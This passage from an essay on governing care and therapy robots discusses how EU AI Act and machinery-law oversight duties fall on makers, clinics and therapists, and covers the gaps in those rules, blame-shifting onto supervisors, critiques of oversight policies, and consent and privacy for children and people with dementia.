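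Neither article places a duty directly on the therapist if she is an employee. Her duties come from her contract, her profession's rules and the law of negligence, under which a court would ask what a reasonably careful therapist would have done. If she works for herself, she is also the deployer and has to make sure she is trained and supported.

The table divides the work among the maker, the clinic and the therapist. The entries for the maker and clinic are based on one reading of broadly worded articles, and those for the therapist reflect ordinary professional practice.

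| Stage | Maker | Clinic | Therapist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first session | Build a working veto and stop, and explain what the software gets wrong | Train the therapist and give her authority to stop the robot | Learn the controls and rule out actions that upset this child |
| During the session | Make sure that proposals reach the screen in time | Keep other work away from the therapist | Watch the child, cancel bad actions and stop the robot if necessary |
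| After the fall | Investigate and fix the fault | Report it, suspend the robot if it may be unsafe and keep the logs | Look after the child and record what happened |

Compensation follows different rules. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. The family would have to show that the robot was defective and caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless. The therapist's mistake would not reduce what the maker owed the child, although the maker might be able to recover some of the money from the clinic. This seems fair, since a four-year-old's family should not have to work out whether the robot's defect or the therapist's mistake mattered more.

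Unlike clinics, parents who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes are not deployers under the AI Act. A mother who supervises her son's insulin pump at night therefore has no duties under Article 26, and the article doesn't require anyone to train her or take over for a night.

### What the rules leave open

Neither Article 14 nor the machinery law sets a maximum delay between a problem and the supervisor's intervention. The closest rule, in the machinery law, requires remote-controlled machines to stop if no validation signal arrives "within a specified time", which the maker chooses. If the maker chose 30 seconds, a robot moving at 0.4 metres a second would travel 12 metres during the wait. In a small flat, that choice would probably break the separate rule that a lost connection must not create a hazard, but the family would have no figure to check.

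The laws also set no limit on how many recipients one person can supervise. In the earlier home-robot example, the average wait for help was about ten times as long with eleven robots per supervisor as with three. A provider could claim that either arrangement was proportionate to the risk.

It is reasonable to leave out such numbers, because systems differ in how quickly someone must intervene. A robot holding a fork near someone's mouth has to stop in a fraction of a second, while a supervisor can wait until the next morning to correct one that reminds people to water their plants. But the law could require each maker to publish the longest delay and the largest number of recipients at which it has tested the supervision. Care providers could then see when they were exceeding the tested limits.

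Technical standards may fill part of the gap. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of a draft European standard on human oversight, has clauses on reaction time, overload and testing for automation bias. Another clause covers cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible, as it usually is when a robot is holding a fork close to someone's face. DIN invited comments on the draft until 7 October 2026.

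The machinery law's workload rule requires designers to avoid monitoring that takes long periods of concentration. The rule sets no limit in minutes, but a company that asks one person to watch quiet robots for eight hours would have trouble showing that it complies.

The rules on records leave gaps. Clinics must keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months, but a family may take longer than that to complain. The machinery law requires some self-learning machines to keep data about their safety decisions for a year, but only so that the maker can prove to the authorities that the machine complies. A family would need another way to get that data, such as a court order. Many near misses would never be reported to the authorities, because the AI Act's definition of a serious incident concerns serious harm. The case of the man in Milan whose robot woke him twice in one night would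 almost certainly not meet that definition.

### The moral crumple zone

When a system fails, the person who was supposed to be watching is often the easiest to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares this person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that the human nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the technology and the companies behind it.

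One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misunderstood what was happening, and much of the early blame fell on them. A parent who trusts the log of a blocked insulin pump has the same problem, because the log can record a dose that the child didn't receive.

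Elish also discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. They had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, because the autopilot normally flew the plane.

The therapist in the earlier example could end up in the same position. If the robot treats silence as consent, its log will record that she had two seconds to cancel the cheer and did nothing. The log may not record that the proposal arrived late or that she was watching the child, as a good therapist should. A reviewer with only the log might conclude that she had agreed to the cheer.

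Supervisors are sometimes at fault, however. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona. American investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers badly and doing too little about the boredom that automation causes. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company and charged only the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Unlike a therapist who sees a warning too late, she had a real chance to prevent the death, but Uber had given her a job in which people predictably stop paying attention.

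A fair investigation would establish what the supervisor could see and how long they had to act before examining what they did. If a typical trained person could not have prevented the harm in that time, the investigation should turn to whoever decided how much time the supervisor would have.

### Why somebody still has to be responsible

Someone on the spot should be responsible. A distressed child needs a particular adult whose job is to notice and help. If two carers each think the other is watching the robot, it may go unwatched.

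Another danger is that everyone escapes blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias warned in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that the makers of learning machines may be unable to predict what their machines will do, while the users cannot control them. A company could then claim that the robot had learned the harmful behaviour by itself, and a clinic that it had only followed the instructions. Naming a responsible person in advance makes it harder to avoid blame in this way.

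The person who answers for a failure need not be the therapist. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argue in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) that it should be possible to trace a system's behaviour to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what the system can do and is aware of their own responsibility for it. If a supervisor has only two seconds to veto an action, the best candidate is probably the engineer or manager who approved that limit, and if one nurse covers eleven robots on a ward, it is whoever wrote the rota.

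Elish's argument and the reply are compatible if an organisation separates the duty to act from liability for the outcome. The therapist can have a clear duty to stop the robot when she sees a child in distress, while a named manager can answer for whether she had the time, training and working equipment to do it. The manager also needs the power to withdraw the robot. Without it, the manager would replace the therapist as the crumple zone and take the blame for a system they could not control.

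### Green's case against relying on oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms, and he argues that the problem begins with the policies themselves. The evidence suggests that people cannot do what the policies expect, partly because they are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. He also argues that the promise of oversight makes faulty algorithms look acceptable, so agencies adopt systems they should have rejected and can blame the overseer when things go wrong.

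Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review and approve the plan. By this standard, there is little evidence that oversight of therapy robots works, because DREAM's trials did not measure how many of the robot's mistakes the therapists caught.

Defenders of the European rules can answer that oversight is only one layer of protection. Article 14 is aimed particularly at risks that remain after the other safeguards. The machinery law treats an emergency stop as a backup and requires a mobile robot to perform its safety functions by itself, even when someone supervises it remotely. This argument is good for collisions but less convincing for chatbots, because no device blocks harmful sentences as dependably as a force sensor stops a robot arm.

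Care also differs from the government decisions that Green studied. A therapist can see a child start to cry, whereas an official who reviews a risk score may never meet the person it concerns or learn whether the score was right. Therabot's staff caught some problems, but nobody knows how many they missed.

If supervision is the only thing that makes a system acceptable and nobody can show that the supervision works, the reasonable response to Green's criticism is to delay using the system rather than drop the supervisor. Public approval of every therapy robot would be slow, but a hospital ethics committee could ask for the same evidence that supervision works before the first session.

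### Consent when someone is behind the robot

DREAM's designers wanted to know what people would accept before children used their robot. Coeckelbergh, Pop and colleagues (2016) report the answers of 416 people in *A Survey of Expectations About the Role of Robots*. Most accepted therapy robots but not ones that replace therapists. Coeckelbergh and colleagues conclude that therapy robots should have supervised autonomy, which they expect to increase trust. The answers also suggested that people might object less to robots resembling animals than to very human-looking ones, though DREAM went on to use the humanoid NAO.

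General approval of therapy robots is not consent to a particular session, and what the child knows also matters. Researchers can defend a Wizard of Oz session by arguing that the parents have agreed, the deception is brief and the robot is engaging because of the illusion. This defence is reasonable when the robot only waves and plays copying games.

The case for not telling a child about the operator is much weaker when the robot invites the child to talk. Children may tell a robot something they would not tell an adult. In the classroom trial with rotating operators, a secret told to the robot could have reached several adults, because the operators briefed one another. If a child might confide in a robot, somebody should explain beforehand that a grown-up helps the robot and can hear what the child says. The explanation may make the robot seem less magical, but without it the child would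 have no way of knowing who was listening.

The AI Act requires that people be told when they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious, but it has no matching rule about a hidden human who speaks through a machine. It also requires organisations that use emotion recognition to inform the people exposed to it. European data protection law requires clear information about who is collecting personal data, in language a child can understand if the information is for a child.

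Supervised autonomy makes it easier to be honest with the child, because the therapist can sit beside the child with the tablet in view. The therapist can say, "If you don't like what it does, tell me and I'll stop it." This tells the child who is in charge and gives the therapist another way to learn that something is wrong. A parent's signed consent should not override the child's refusal. The Declaration of Helsinki, the main international statement of ethics for medical research, asks researchers to respect a refusal even from people who cannot legally consent.

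People with dementia may forget by the afternoon what they consented to in the morning, but they may still be able to make some decisions. In England, for example, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that adults can make their own decisions and requires capacity to be assessed separately for each one. Someone may be unable to judge a year-long monitoring contract but able to say they do not want the robot in the room. Staff should therefore explain the robot again at each visit and, if the person turns away from it or pushes it, treat that as a refusal, whatever a relative has signed.

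Deception is also harder to undo when someone has dementia. Robert and Linda Sparrow argue in *In the Hands of Machines?* (2006) that robot companions can benefit older people only by misleading them about what the robots are. This seems too strict if someone simply enjoys stroking a mechanical seal. But a resident who hears a friendly voice from a robot may not realise that a stranger in another building is speaking and can see the bedroom. The resident may forget an explanation given at the start of the month, so the operator should give their name each time they speak.

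### Looking into someone's home

A remote supervisor can protect people better by seeing more of their home, but each extra camera reduces their privacy. The machinery law requires a complete and accurate view of the robot's movements, but this does not necessarily require video. MoveCare's map was usually enough to explain why a robot had stopped, but it would not show whether a man on the kitchen floor was injured.

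MoveCare required caregivers to get the user's permission before driving the robot, which could prevent them from using it after a fall, so the user could agree to an exception in advance. For example, a caregiver might be allowed to switch on the camera if the system has detected a call for help and the user has not answered a phone call within two minutes. A light and a spoken announcement would alert the user that somebody was watching, and a record of each viewing would let the user check later that it had been necessary.

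The user cannot consent to the camera on behalf of everyone else in the home. A cleaner, a visiting grandchild or a neighbour discussing her marriage may appear on the screen. A sign by the door would warn them, but a button that turns off the camera during visits would protect them better. While the camera is off, the visitor can usually phone for help if something goes wrong.
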